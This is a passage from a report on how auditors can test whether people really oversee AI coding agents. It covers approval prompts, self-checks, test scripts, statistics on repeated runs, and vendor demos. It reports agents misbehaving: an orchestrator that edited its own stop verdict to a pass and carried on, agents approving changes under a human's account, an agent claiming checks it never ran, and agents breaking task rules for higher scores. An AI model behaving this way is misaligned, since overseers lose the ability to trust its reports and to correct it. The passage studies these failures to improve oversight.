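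Replacing some approval prompts with rules does not necessarily help. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved or rejected every action, another had a model review them, and a third set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

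The group that wrote rules blocked the smallest share of unrequested actions, 20.1 percentage points less than the group that decided every action and 14.5 points less than the model. Its participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. Of the 148 unrequested actions that ran in this group, 133 ran because the person approved them when asked. These approvals may not all be mistakes, since some participants may have been happy with an action they had not requested. But a vendor that advertises user-written rules should say how often those rules allow or block an action without prompting the user.

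### Checks that the agent carries out itself

A reviewer who cannot watch every action may rely on the agent to report problems. Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, studied the logs of a workflow for Claude Code in which almost every control is an instruction to the model. The user approves each stage of the work. An orchestrator agent then gives each task to another agent, with a list of the files that agent may change. After each block of tasks, the orchestrator compares the project's files with an earlier inventory and is supposed to stop if it finds a change that no task declared.

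Across nine pieces of work, the orchestrator flagged undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks. The check stopped work in only four cases. In another case, the orchestrator logged a stop and, seconds later, ran a script to change the verdict to a pass. The script edited the wrong row, so the log still showed the stop. Four minutes later, the orchestrator checked the next block without having heard from the user.

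Six of the 11 flagged checks involved changes by a cloud storage sync program, so most of the stops and warnings did not concern a disobedient agent. But the researchers also found undeclared changes in checks that the orchestrator had recorded as clean, so the 11 cases are only the ones it reported. If an agent performs a check and also records the result, a clean log is not independent evidence that the control worked.

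Abdo and Brom designed the workflow and were its only users, and Claude Code did much of the analysis. They did not compare their results with work done without these controls. Their results cannot show how often such instructions fail elsewhere or what the instructions prevented. Abdo and Brom suggest having ordinary software run the check and impose the stop, but they have not tested this.

They also note that an agent can execute a different action from the one a person approved. They cite the Bashi AI case as an example of another weakness in approval records, because the name on an approval did not show who had made the decision.

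### Who gave the approval

Bashi AI merged 263 changes into the main version of its product between October 3 and October 16, 2026, not counting automatic updates to outside components. Its rule requiring a second person's approval was on throughout. Every change had an approval from an account other than the author's and had passed the required test before it was merged. For 71 of them, or 27 percent, an agent submitted the only valid approval through the technical lead's account.

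Manji, the technical lead, had set up the process so that an agent reviewed a colleague's change, confirmed that the tests had passed and submitted the approval through Manji's account. Sometimes the agent was passing on Manji's decision, and sometimes Manji left the decision to the agent. Nobody recorded which, and GitHub's records look the same in both cases. The study shows only that nobody can now establish who decided on the 71 changes, not that they lacked a human decision.

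This mattered because the company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an independent examination of how a service company protects its customers' data. It planned to use the approvals as evidence that a second person had reviewed each change. By October 16, 43 of the 71 changes had reached the live product. Agents had also helped prepare 57 of the 71, so the record could show one person checking another's work when agents had done both parts.

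The other 192 approvals came from two engineers' accounts, but even these may not be purely human reviews. One engineer reported having agents read the changes, run tests and draft the reviews. The engineer then checked the agents' findings and decided whether to approve, so a human made the decision, but it depended on what the agents noticed. The same engineer also approved two changes "with one precondition", which GitHub recorded as ordinary approvals. The company merged both without meeting the condition.

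Giving each agent its own account would make the record clearer, but on GitHub an account that can propose changes can also submit reviews. Manji recommends configuring the rule to count only approvals from a list of people and keeping those people's credentials away from agents. Signed records of each step in software development, such as those from the in-toto project, also identify only the key that was used, so if an agent signs with a person's key, the record will name the person.

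The same question arises for approvals in an agent framework such as LangGraph, where the auditor has to trace each answer to a login or another action that the agent cannot perform.

### What inspection still establishes

Checking the code for an approval step is useful even though people often approve prompts without reading them. A person cannot stop an action if the program never prompts for approval or proceeds regardless of the answer, and inspection can establish whether it does either. A route that skips approval refutes an oversight claim, however attentive the reviewer is. If there is no such route, the claim can still fail because of the settings, the reviewer or the account.

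Checking a necessary condition can also uncover failures. Manji wrote a short procedure that used GitHub's records to check whether the exact version of each change that the company merged had an approval and a passing test before the merge. The procedure could not show whether a person or an agent had given the approval, but it found that only 41 of 59 merges in the week before October 3 met both conditions. The failures included four changes that a script had wrongly recorded in the company's log as passing their tests.

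To go beyond these conditions, an outside auditor needs the cooperation of the vendor and usually of the customer too.

| Question | What the auditor should ask for |
|---|---|
| Does the inspected source match the running program? | The hash of the installed file and a signed build record; for a hosted service, access to the records of what the vendor deployed and when |
| Which settings apply? | The combined settings from a real installation, including those that the calling program supplies, and a history of changes |
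| Which instructions does the model receive? | The instruction files and skills from a sample of real sessions |
| Does a hosted model review actions? | The dates of changes to that model and its policy, and permission to test it |
| Do reviewers notice dangerous actions? | The number of prompts each reviewer receives, and the results of harmless test prompts |
| Who made the decision? | Login records for approvals, and a list of the people and programs that can use each approver's account |

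Test prompts like Anthropic's, in which only the displayed text changes, would let an organization test its reviewers without running anything dangerous. The organization should mix these prompts with ordinary work and include some late in long sessions. It should tell reviewers in advance that it runs such tests, but not when, because reviewers who know a test is under way may read more carefully than usual.

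Some of this evidence may no longer exist when an auditor asks for it. Claude Code deletes its session transcripts after about 30 days, so Manji could not examine how agents had acted in the first weeks of the project. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20 percent of developers said they logged or audited their agents' actions. Before the period under audit begins, the auditor should therefore agree with the organization on what to record and how long to keep it.

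## Testing the controls and repeating the runs

After reading the code for an approval step, an auditor should also run it. This is difficult with a real model, which may never request the dangerous action that the control is meant to stop. If the model doesn't request a file's deletion, the file remains whether or not the approval step works. The auditor can avoid this problem by replacing the model with a script that always requests the same tool call.

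### Replacing the model with a script

An agent framework can run on any replies in the right format, whether or not a model wrote them. LangChain's *Unit testing* describes a fake model, `GenericFakeChatModel`, that returns prepared replies in order. In its example, the first reply calls a weather tool and the second answers the user. The agent's loop runs as usual, so a tester can swap the weather tool for a deletion tool and add the approval middleware.

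The JavaScript version of the scripted model can also return errors, according to LangChain's *testing*, so a tester can see what the agent does when the model service fails. Temporal, whose software runs long-lived programs, supplies a similar scripted model and a scripted tool for Deep Agents.

A test of a rejection might look like this:

```
deletions = 0
delete_file(path): deletions = deletions + 1

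script: request delete_file("a.txt"), then answer "Done"

start the agent and wait for the approval prompt
check that deletions == 0
reject the request and let the run finish
check that deletions == 0
```

The test counts deletions because the conversation doesn't reliably show what happened. This script outputs "Done" even if the reviewer rejected the call. The counter belongs in the last function before the side effect, so that it counts calls from every route. In the toy agent with ten functions, that would be `delete_file`.

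A tester can also write a script that requests the same deletion again after each refusal. Deep Agents sends the model a message not to repeat a rejected call, but the script does not respond to that message, so the test shows whether the code also stops the second attempt. The tester should set a limit on the number of steps, or the run may never end.

### Nine tests of an approval step

The tests below suit the claim that a person approves every deletion. Unless the table states otherwise, the script requests one deletion, of `a.txt`.

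| Test | What the tester does | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Approves the request | No deletion before the answer, exactly one after it |
| Rejection | Rejects the request | No deletion, and the model receives the refusal |
| Edited arguments | Changes `a.txt` to `b.txt` and approves | One deletion, of `b.txt` |
| No answer | Leaves the prompt open past any time limit | No deletion |
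| Malformed answer | Sends an unknown decision, then an empty one | No deletion, and an error or a new prompt |
| Restart while waiting | Stops the program at the prompt, starts it again and approves | The same request returns, and one deletion follows the answer |
| Parallel calls | Has the script request `a.txt` and `b.txt` together, approves the first and rejects the second | One deletion, of `a.txt` |
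| Sub-agent | Has a scripted sub-agent request the deletion | No deletion until a person approves, then exactly one |
| Unattended run | Starts the agent with nobody to answer | No deletion, and the run waits or records a refusal |

LangChain's JavaScript middleware drops an approved call if the reviewer rejects another in the same batch, so the parallel test would count no deletions. The program has ignored an approval, but it hasn't taken an unapproved action. An auditor should report this separately from a deletion that nobody approved, which is a worse failure.

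The test with edited arguments should also cover repeated calls, because LangChain warns that a large edit may lead the model to reconsider and run the tool several times. The script can request `a.txt` again after the reviewer has substituted `b.txt`, and this second request should prompt the reviewer again. The tester should also try an edit with the wrong type of value, such as a number in place of a file name, because in LangChain's per-call mode, LangGraph does not check edited arguments for tools that define them in a raw JSON schema.

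The restart test requires saved state that remains after the program stops. LangChain's `InMemorySaver`, which is convenient for testing, keeps the state in the program's memory, so a test that uses it can pause and resume a run but cannot show what happens after a crash. The tester needs the kind of database that the real product uses and a deletion counter stored outside the program.

The expected result of the unattended test depends on the claim being checked. Gemini CLI's mode for scripts approves everything, so the deletion would go ahead. That would contradict "a person approves every deletion" but not "a person approves deletions in interactive sessions".

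### LangChain's tests and Codex's built-in examples

Developers often publish their own tests, which show an auditor the cases they considered. Supermodel Tools' *test_human_in_the_loop.py* lists 18 tests of LangChain's Python approval middleware as of February 2026, covering approvals, edits, rejections and several calls at once. None of the test names refers to a restart, a sub-agent or an unattended run, although LangChain may test those elsewhere.

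The rejection test in Supermodel Tools' *test_human_in_the_loop_middleware_single_tool_response()* calls the middleware directly, without a model or the agent's loop. It builds a message containing a tool call, replaces `interrupt` with a function that returns a rejection, and checks that the middleware returns the reviewer's message as the tool's result. No tool runs, so the test would still pass if a fault elsewhere in the agent executed the rejected call. Unit tests normally examine one component like this, so an auditor also needs a test of the whole loop.

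Other tests in the file cover malformed answers. They check that the middleware raises an error for an unknown type of decision, as in Supermodel Tools' *test_human_in_the_loop_middleware_unknown_response_type()*, and for an edit to a tool that does not permit edits.

A passing test shows that the code behaves as its developer intended, which may differ from what a vendor claims. In one of LangChain's tests, the model calls a tool that is missing from the approval map, and the test passes only if the middleware does nothing. If a vendor claimed that the middleware makes every tool wait for approval, this passing test would be evidence against the claim.

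Policy rules in Codex CLI can include examples that also serve as tests, because they reveal a mistake in the pattern before the rule takes effect. OpenAI's *Rules* shows a rule that requires approval before commands beginning with `gh pr view`, which displays a proposed change on GitHub. The rule lists three commands that it should match and one that it should not, in which an option separates `pr` from `view`.

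A rule's examples check only its pattern. If the author leaves out the decision, Codex uses the default, "allow", and the examples still pass. Matching commands then run outside the sandbox without a prompt. The auditor can catch this with `codex execpolicy check`, which reports the decision the rules produce for a given command. When several rules match, the strictest decision applies. OpenAI's *feat* (2025) introduced a test file in which one test combines a rule that prompts for every `git` command with a rule that forbids `git commit`, then checks that `git status` leads to a prompt and `git commit` to a refusal.

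Codex splits a simple shell script such as `git add . && rm -rf /` into two commands and checks each, so a rule that allows `git add` does not also allow the deletion. If a script contains features such as redirection, variables or wildcards, Codex applies the rules to the entire invocation without splitting it. An auditor should test both kinds of script and confirm that the sandbox or an approval prompt covers scripts that Codex doesn't split.

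### Removing the check to test the tests

A test can pass because it checks too little. In mutation testing, a developer deliberately breaks the program and runs the tests again. If they all still pass, they do not depend on the code that the developer broke. The first change to try on an approval step is removing it.

| Change to the program | Approval test that only checks that the file is gone | Rejection test | Test with no answer |
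|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the approval step | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Treat every answer as a yes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Treat a timeout as a yes | Passes | Passes | Fails |

A developer who wrote only the approval test would see it pass on a program with no approval step. The version in the earlier table also requires that nothing is deleted before the answer, so it would fail on the first change.

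One of LangChain's tests would detect the removal of the check it covers. Supermodel Tools' *test_human_in_the_loop_middleware_sequence_mismatch()* supplies no decisions for one tool call, then two decisions, and requires a particular error each time. If somebody deleted the code that compares the number of decisions with the number of tool calls, that error would not appear and the test would fail. By contrast, the built-in examples in a Codex rule still pass after somebody deletes the line containing the decision.

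Tests can still pass after such a change without being faulty, because the program may check the same call twice and the other check still stops the deletion. Mutation testing cannot reveal a route that never had a check, because there is nothing to remove, so the auditor needs the graph search to find it. The auditor should do all of this work in a separate copy of the program with fake tools, since a broken check could let a real action through.

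### Why full runs differ

A scripted test normally gives the same result every time, unless the fault depends on timing. But it cannot show how often a real model obeys an instruction to ask before deleting a file, or how often the model proposes an action that needs approval. The auditor has to measure these rates with full runs, which can differ even when the request is identical.

Sampling is one reason repeated runs can differ. A model produces text in small pieces called tokens. It assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software running the model usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software picks the most probable token.

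Outputs can still vary at temperature zero because computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change a sum. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one is selected, and all the later text then builds on a different token.

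In 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines concluded that model services give varying outputs mainly because server load varies, which changes the batch size (quoted in Willison, 2025). Its experiment produced 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs, according to Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026). All the outputs matched when the company used routines that make the arithmetic independent of batch size. Morph puts the overhead of full determinism at about 34 percent. An auditor testing someone else's hosted model usually cannot choose to use these routines.

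The model may also change between runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) fixed their agent versions and model names, but the companies hosting the models chose which build to run under each name, and nobody recorded the choice. Websites and files can change too, so an auditor can restore the same folder before each run and give the agent saved copies of web pages.

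Controlling the conditions of a run helps make its results repeatable. The benchmark *ContractBench* (2026) uses a simulated clock, fixed random seeds, temperature zero and fixed model identifiers. Of 733 combinations of model and task, 86.6 percent gave the same result in all three runs. Most of the variation came from a few tasks in which timing mattered.

### How much repeated runs vary

The largest of these studies, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), tested three models in two simple harnesses, each at two temperatures, on 500 software problems. Every combination was run ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The gap between the best and worst of the ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across combinations, and results still varied at temperature zero.

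A small difference between runs can grow, even at temperature zero. In two attempts at the same problem, a model wrote identical text for 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. The "Let me search" attempt went straight to one file and later put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole folder and solved the problem.

An overall score can hide differences between runs. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), two models each completed a whole benchmark three times. The standard deviations of their success rates were only 1.21 and 0.70 percentage points, and the variation did not change their ranking. But results for a single task can vary much more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one attempt at an expense reimbursement task and 0.10 on another. Similarly, if an agent asks for approval in 95 percent of runs every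 month, a user still can't tell from that average whether it will ask in a particular run.

An agent can also call the same tools in the same order on each run but with different arguments, a pattern described in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026). A rule that checks only tool names would treat these runs identically, but one that requires approval only for payments above a certain amount, or only for certain folders, might produce a prompt in one run and not in the next.

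Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested agents on a single task, improving a program that predicts flight delays, and scored the resulting programs on flights the agents had never seen. They ran each of six combinations of agent and model 52 times. The typical standard deviation in scores between runs of one combination was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst average scores. Comparing three runs of each would have put the weaker combination ahead 28 to 44 percent of the time. Retraining a finished program from scratch changed its score by only about 0.0002, so most of the variation came from the agents' work.

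The task's rules were instructions to the agent, and 10 of the 312 runs broke them. Some of these runs trained on data the agent was supposed to use only for evaluation. They included the seven highest-scoring runs, so an organization that kept the best result without checking how the agent got it would probably have chosen a violation. The researchers found the violations by tracing how each finished program used its data, then reading every suspicious case.

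Detecting a small difference between two versions of a control takes many runs. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that detecting a two-point improvement in the success rate on their benchmark takes about nine runs of each agent over all 500 problems, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. A vendor that reports that its agent asks for approval slightly more often should therefore state how many times it ran the test.

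### The chance that every run succeeds

An average success rate can make a control sound more dependable than it is. Pass^k is the chance that *k* independent runs all succeed. If each run succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass^k = *p*ᵏ

Suppose an agent is instructed to ask before deleting a file, and it asks in 90 percent of runs. The probability that it asks in all eight of eight runs, called pass^8, is 0.9⁸, or about 43 percent. The agent is therefore more likely than not to skip the question at least once.

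The similarly named pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. For the same agent, pass@8 is 1 − 0.1⁸, or 99.999999 percent. That figure is useful to a programmer who will choose the best of eight solutions, but not for judging a control on deletions, because an agent that asks first in seven runs can still delete a file without asking in the eighth.

The simple formula applies only if every task is equally difficult. Suppose an agent always asks in one kind of task and asks 80 percent of the time in another. Its average is still 90 percent, but pass^8 averaged over the two kinds is (1 + 0.8⁸) / 2, or about 58 percent. The auditor should therefore calculate pass^k for each task before averaging. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4 percent of problems on average. If all the problems had been equally difficult, its chance of solving a given problem five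 times out of five would have been only 0.5 percent. The measured figure was 15.5 percent, because the agent solved some problems reliably and others hardly ever.

In practice, the auditor does not know *p* and has to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. Bjarnason and colleagues use this formula for a task with *c* successes in *m* runs:

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

C(*m*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *m*. With nine successes in ten runs and *k* = 8, the estimate is 9 / 45, or 20 percent. With eight successes it would be about 2 percent, and with ten it would be 100 percent. Because one success more or less changes the estimate this much, ten runs are far too few to estimate pass^8 for a single task.

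### Replaying a trace and rerunning the agent

A tester can rerun an agent with the same request, letting the model produce new replies, to see what the agent might do next time. To help establish what the agent did before, the tester can replay a trace using the model's replies from that earlier run.

The design of OpenHands suits replay. Barbaste and colleagues describe its loop as an event-sourced conversation over a persistent event log. An event-sourced program records each message, action and result in an ordered list, and it can rebuild its state by reading the list from the beginning. An auditor could use such a log to reconstruct what information the agent had when it proposed a deletion. The log contains only what the program recorded, so the auditor should check that it includes approval requests, the answers and who gave them.

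A replay must not repeat the side effects. Reading the results from the log is safe, but sending the recorded tool calls to real tools could delete files or send emails again. The tester should connect the replay to fake tools.

Replay is also useful after a developer repairs a control. If a recorded run contains an unapproved deletion, the tester can feed the recorded model replies to the repaired program and check that the deletion now waits for approval. The recording no longer helps once events differ from the original run. If the original reviewer approved a request and the tester rejects it, the recording doesn't include the model's response to a rejection, so the tester has to write that reply or rerun the agent from there.

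### Bugs that need a particular model output

Some faults appear only when a model produces a particular output and the code handles it badly. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, searched for such faults in 32,373 issues from Codex, Gemini CLI, LangChain and CrewAI. They filtered the issues down to 3,037 bug reports with enough discussion to analyze, read those by hand, and found 255 such faults, or 8.4 percent of the reports.

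| Symptom | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Wrong result with no error or warning | 108 |
| Crash | 71 |
| Error message in place of a normal reply | 34 |
| The agent repeats the same action | 33 |
| The agent stops responding | 9 |

The filters favored reports that attracted discussion, so 8.4 percent is not the share among all bugs in these programs. Chen and colleagues did not count oversight failures separately, but several of their cases directly concern oversight.

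In one Codex issue, the agent claimed to have started a program, opened the browser's developer tools and checked the network traffic. The user had never given it access to those tools, and Codex had no record of the calls. A reviewer who relied on the agent's account would have accepted a check that never happened, because only the log of tool calls showed otherwise.

In a Gemini CLI issue, the model put part of a Git commit message between backticks, a common way to format code. When Gemini CLI passed the message through the shell, the shell treated that part as a command. A person who approves a call like this sees an ordinary message, so an auditor should check that the program passes arguments to the shell as plain text.

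In another Codex issue, a command exceeded its time limit and Codex ended the main process, but a second process that the command had started kept running, and Codex kept waiting for it. To test a claim that a person can stop the agent, a reviewer should therefore check which processes are still running after the stop button is pressed, as well as what the screen shows.

These bugs are hard to find just by reading the code. The code may look reasonable for every output the reader thinks of, and the model's output may be reasonable too. The same kind of output also affects programs differently. When a model supplied a tool argument that the code was not written to handle, LangChain crashed in 11 of 12 cases, while Gemini CLI most often kept retrying. To confirm that a control works, the auditor therefore also has to test outputs the developer did not expect, such as an empty reply, a missing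 argument or a tool that does not exist.

Developers do not always repair these faults in code. One user reported that Codex had overwritten their changes to a file without asking, and suggested that the program check the file's version before each edit. An OpenAI developer replied that the company had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level". Protection that depends on the model must be tested with repeated runs for each new model. Of the 255 bugs, 62 led to an accepted change in the program's code, and developers attributed 39 to the model.

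Chen and colleagues recommend that tests preserve or imitate the output that triggered the bug. An auditor who finds a failure in a full run should copy the exact model reply from the trace into a scripted test. The model may not produce that reply again for months, but the test will replay it after every code change.

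## What a demonstration can and cannot establish

Most buyers see only a vendor's demonstration, a live or recorded run chosen by the vendor, and never its tests. If the run is genuine, it establishes that the behavior is possible in that setup. For example, an agent that pauses before deleting `customers.csv` and waits for a click has a working approval step in at least one version, with one configuration and for one kind of request.

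A demonstration of a failure can prove more, because one genuine recording of an unapproved deletion refutes the claim that a person approves every deletion.

### An approval prompt on the screen

Suppose a vendor records a short video in which the agent proposes to delete `customers.csv`, a prompt appears, the presenter clicks "Approve", and the file disappears. The video is consistent with the claim but leaves most of an auditor's questions unanswered.

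| Question left open | Why the video does not answer it |
|---|---|
| Do other tools need approval? | The agent used the deletion tool, but a shell command could delete the same file |
| What happens after an error? | The approval step worked, so its failure rule never applied |
| Does approval survive a restart? | The presenter answered while the program was still running |
| Do sub-agents ask too? | The main agent made the request |
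| What happens in an unattended run? | The presenter was there to answer |
| Does a refusal stop the action? | The presenter approved it |

A video in which the presenter approves a deletion and the file disappears doesn't show that refusing would have prevented the deletion. A program that deleted the file after any answer would produce the same video, so the demonstration also has to show the presenter refusing.

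The source code can answer several of these questions, so more demonstrations would help mainly with behavior that depends on the model.

### What a series of clean runs shows

Suppose an agent fails to ask in a fraction *p* of runs, and the runs are independent. The chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with *n* clean runs is the one at which such a streak would occur only 5 percent of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95 percent upper bound:

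*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

One clean run therefore rules out almost nothing. The bound is the highest failure rate at which the clean runs would not be surprising, and the actual rate may be far lower or even zero. Even after 59 clean runs, the bound is about 5 percent, and an agent that fails at that rate has a 64 percent chance of failing at least once in 20 runs of regular use, by the same reasoning as pass^k.

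Only runs in which the agent could have failed count toward *n*. If the agent never tried to delete anything in 40 of the 59 runs, 19 remain, and the bound rises to about 15 percent.

The formula also assumes that the vendor reports every run. Suppose an agent skips the approval question half the time. The vendor records about 20 takes, gets ten clean ones and publishes those. A viewer who knew only about the ten would calculate a bound of 26 percent on the skip rate, when the true rate is 50 percent. The vendor need not intend to deceive anyone, since people who make videos normally discard bad takes. But without the total number of attempts, the viewer cannot calculate a valid bound.

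The runs must also resemble the work the agent will do for customers. If all 59 runs delete a file through the main agent, the bound doesn't apply to deletions by sub-agents. If half of a customer's deletions go through sub-agents that never ask for approval, half will happen without it, even though every demonstration run passed.

Repeating a scripted test adds almost no evidence, because the runs are not independent. For a control enforced in code, nine different tests are more useful than 59 runs of the same test.

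Three well-known demonstrations show how these problems arise in practice. They concern what an AI system could do and how little help it needed. An auditor can apply the same checks to a demonstration of oversight, although none of the companies offered theirs as evidence that a person could stop an agent.

### Google's Gemini video

Google introduced its Gemini model in December 2023 with a video in which a person draws, talks and handles objects while the AI appears to respond in real time. In a notice at the start, Google said it had shortened sequences throughout. *Google Unlists Gemini Video After NAD Inquiry* (Mon, 2024) explains that viewers had to click "more" in the description below the video to read that Google had also reduced the delays.

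Google's staff had given Gemini typed prompts and still images from the footage, not live speech or video. Google explained much of this in a developer blog post, *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), on the day it released the video. The post reproduced prompts behind several scenes, so outsiders could compare them with what the video appeared to show.

BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* compared the video with the prompts actually used. In one scene, Gemini seems to work out what a rubber duck is made of after hearing it squeak, but a typed prompt had mentioned the squeak. In another, Gemini seems to invent a game in which the player points to countries on a map, but the real prompt included the rules and examples of a right and a wrong answer.

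In a third scene, Gemini tracks a ball hidden under one of three moving cups. Chen's version of the prompt numbered the cups, stated where the ball was and worked through two swaps before asking about a third. Chen acknowledged that Gemini would not always succeed and that swapping two empty cups sometimes confused it. The post showed that the trick was possible but gave no success rate.

Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, defended the video as "completely real" because the prompts and responses were real (Robison, 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*). That defense addresses the model's outputs, but critics objected mainly to how the video presented the inputs, since viewers thought they were watching a model interpret live video and sound.

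The National Advertising Division, part of the US self-regulatory body BBB National Programs, later opened an inquiry into whether the video accurately showed Gemini's performance and speed. Google agreed to unlist the video, but people could still watch it alongside the blog post explaining how Google had made it. According to BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video* (2024), the division did not review the claims on their merits, so the outcome is not a finding that Google misled anyone.

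A video of an approval step could mislead even if every prompt and click in it were real. Suppose the presenter spends ten minutes reading a script before approving the command that runs it, and an editor cuts those ten minutes. Viewers would conclude that a reviewer can judge such a command at a glance.

### Cognition's freelance job video

In March 2024 the startup Cognition introduced Devin, a coding agent. Cognition's *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* stated that the company had given Devin "real jobs on Upwork", a freelance marketplace, and that Devin could do them. An accompanying video showed it working on one such job, which involved getting an existing machine-learning project to run.

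The product was in early access, so most outsiders could not repeat the run, but they could compare the video with the job posting and the project's public code. A software engineer who publishes videos as Internet of Bugs did this and found that the job in the video differed from the one the customer had posted. The customer wanted instructions for running the project on Amazon's cloud service, but Devin wrote code instead. The engineer also objected that Cognition had promised in the video's description that viewers would see Devin earn money for its work, which the video did not show.

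Some of the repairs in the video also looked less impressive after this comparison. Devin fixed errors in files that did not exist in the public project, so it had probably created those files itself. The project's own instructions still worked after a one-line change. The engineer finished the job in about half an hour, whereas the timestamps in the video stretched over many hours into the next day. The timestamps are weaker evidence than the other findings because they do not show how much of that time Devin spent working.

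Some early users defended Devin. LeadDev reported that Patrick Collison, a cofounder of Stripe, said the examples were not just cherry-picked and that Devin was impressive in practice. Such testimony is useful because it comes from runs that Cognition did not select, but it doesn't include a count of attempts and failures. Collison's view of Devin could be right even if the description of this video was wrong. One participant in an online discussion of the criticism complained that Cognition had not responded.

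An auditor watching a demonstration of an approval prompt should compare the action shown with the action claimed. If the vendor claims that the agent asks before deleting customer data, but the video shows it asking before deleting a temporary file it has just created, the video establishes only that some deletions produce a prompt.

A demonstration also becomes outdated when the model changes. The AI Agent Index's *Devin* entry lists the product's underlying model as variable. The 2024 video is therefore poor evidence of what Devin can or cannot do now.

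### Cursor's browser

Cursor, which makes a popular AI code editor, gave outsiders much more to inspect. In January 2026, it described an experiment in which hundreds of agents worked on the same program. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin wrote that the goal was "building a web browser from scratch" and that the agents had run for close to a week and written over a million lines of code. The post included images of the browser and a link to its source code.

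Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, made a broader claim on X. He wrote that the browser "kind of works" and that the agents had run for a week without any human intervention, according to Goldman (2026) in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*.

Two days after Cursor's post, a programmer tried to build the browser from the published code and got 34 errors. The programmer then checked the most recent 100 commits and found none that compiled cleanly (embedding-shapes, 2026, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*). Cursor's post had not identified a working commit, so nobody outside the company could tell which version had produced the images.

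This check showed that the published code did not build at that time. embedding-shapes also suggested that the browser had never been able to build, but the evidence does not establish this. The project had nearly 30,000 commits, and Cursor later reported a peak of about 1,000 per hour. At that rate, 100 consecutive commits could cover as little as six minutes. The commits were also not independent, because a single unrepaired error would break all of them.

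Lin, under the name Wilson, replied in an online discussion that a newer snapshot fixed the build. The agents sometimes left the code incomplete but eventually brought it back to a working state, and Lin maintained that this had been true when the post appeared. The newer snapshot was a different version, so it could not prove what had been true at that time.

Outsiders could test whether the browser worked. Willison (2026) followed the new build instructions and got a browser window that displayed real pages, as he described in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a comment on Cursor's post. The Google homepage had wrongly styled buttons and a large stray icon, but the pages were readable, so "kind of works" was a fair description of that version.

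Whether the rendering engine was built "from scratch" was harder to settle. The forum user nindalf pointed out that Truell had described it as "from-scratch", although the project's list of outside components included a package for running JavaScript and parts of Servo, an existing browser engine. nindalf concluded that the browser was essentially Servo. But a list of components does not show how much the browser relies on each one. In the same discussion as Lin, another participant replied that the browser used Servo for a few tasks, such as splitting HTML into tokens, and that the agents had written most of the layout code.

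Lin accepted part of the criticism and began removing components that the agents could have written themselves. In Willison's interview *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026), Lin explained that the agents had chosen these components and that the instructions had not specified which ones were acceptable. The agents had also switched off the browser's unfinished JavaScript engine. Cursor's critics and defenders could settle the argument about Servo only by reading the code that called each component. Similarly, if a product's list of components includes an approval package, claims about that package can be settled only by reading the code that calls it.

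Later reviews criticized the code. In *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026), Software Improvement Group used its own commercial tool to rate the code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability. In The Register's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*, the browser engineer Oliver Medhurst called the code bloated but was impressed that the browser worked at all. These reviews do not contradict the claim that agents built the browser, and Cursor had presented it as an experiment.

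The claim about human intervention depends on what counts as intervening. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, a longer account that Cursor published afterward, Lin wrote that agents made "the vast majority of the commits" and that the system needed no intervention once it started. Between runs, however, people rewrote the instructions. The instructions for a later run, for example, listed libraries the agents must not use. Lin's claim can still be true if "intervention" means action during a run, but a reader of Truell's post might assume that nobody had influenced the project.

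The phrase "the vast majority" also leaves some commits unexplained. One person in the online discussion asked Lin who had made certain commits. The author name on a commit would not fully answer that question, just as an account name could not show who had approved the changes at Bashi AI. Cursor has better evidence because it logged all the agents' messages, actions and command outputs with timestamps. Publishing those logs would let outsiders check how much people had contributed.

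The experiment also shows why a long autonomous run is not evidence of oversight. When Willison asked about the longest run without human intervention, Lin said that nobody could redirect the agents after a run began and that "the only thing you can do is stop it". The fact that no human corrected the agents during the week doesn't show that they needed no correction. A run that nobody stops also doesn't show how quickly a person could stop the roughly 2,000 agents running at the peak.

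### What a useful demonstration would publish

Cursor published enough for outsiders to find a broken build, test a repair and argue about specific components. It could have avoided much of the dispute by naming the commit behind the images. *Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (2026) does this for a smaller project, a graphics renderer that AI agents wrote. It identifies the exact revision and program file that the researchers tested, the model (DeepSeek V4 Flash) and the cost of running it ($36). It also gives the duration of each test run and the time limits.

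The paper gives a development time of 65.9 hours, but explains that this is the interval between the agents' first and last commits, not a measure of how much they worked. It states that the agents' total working hours are unreported.

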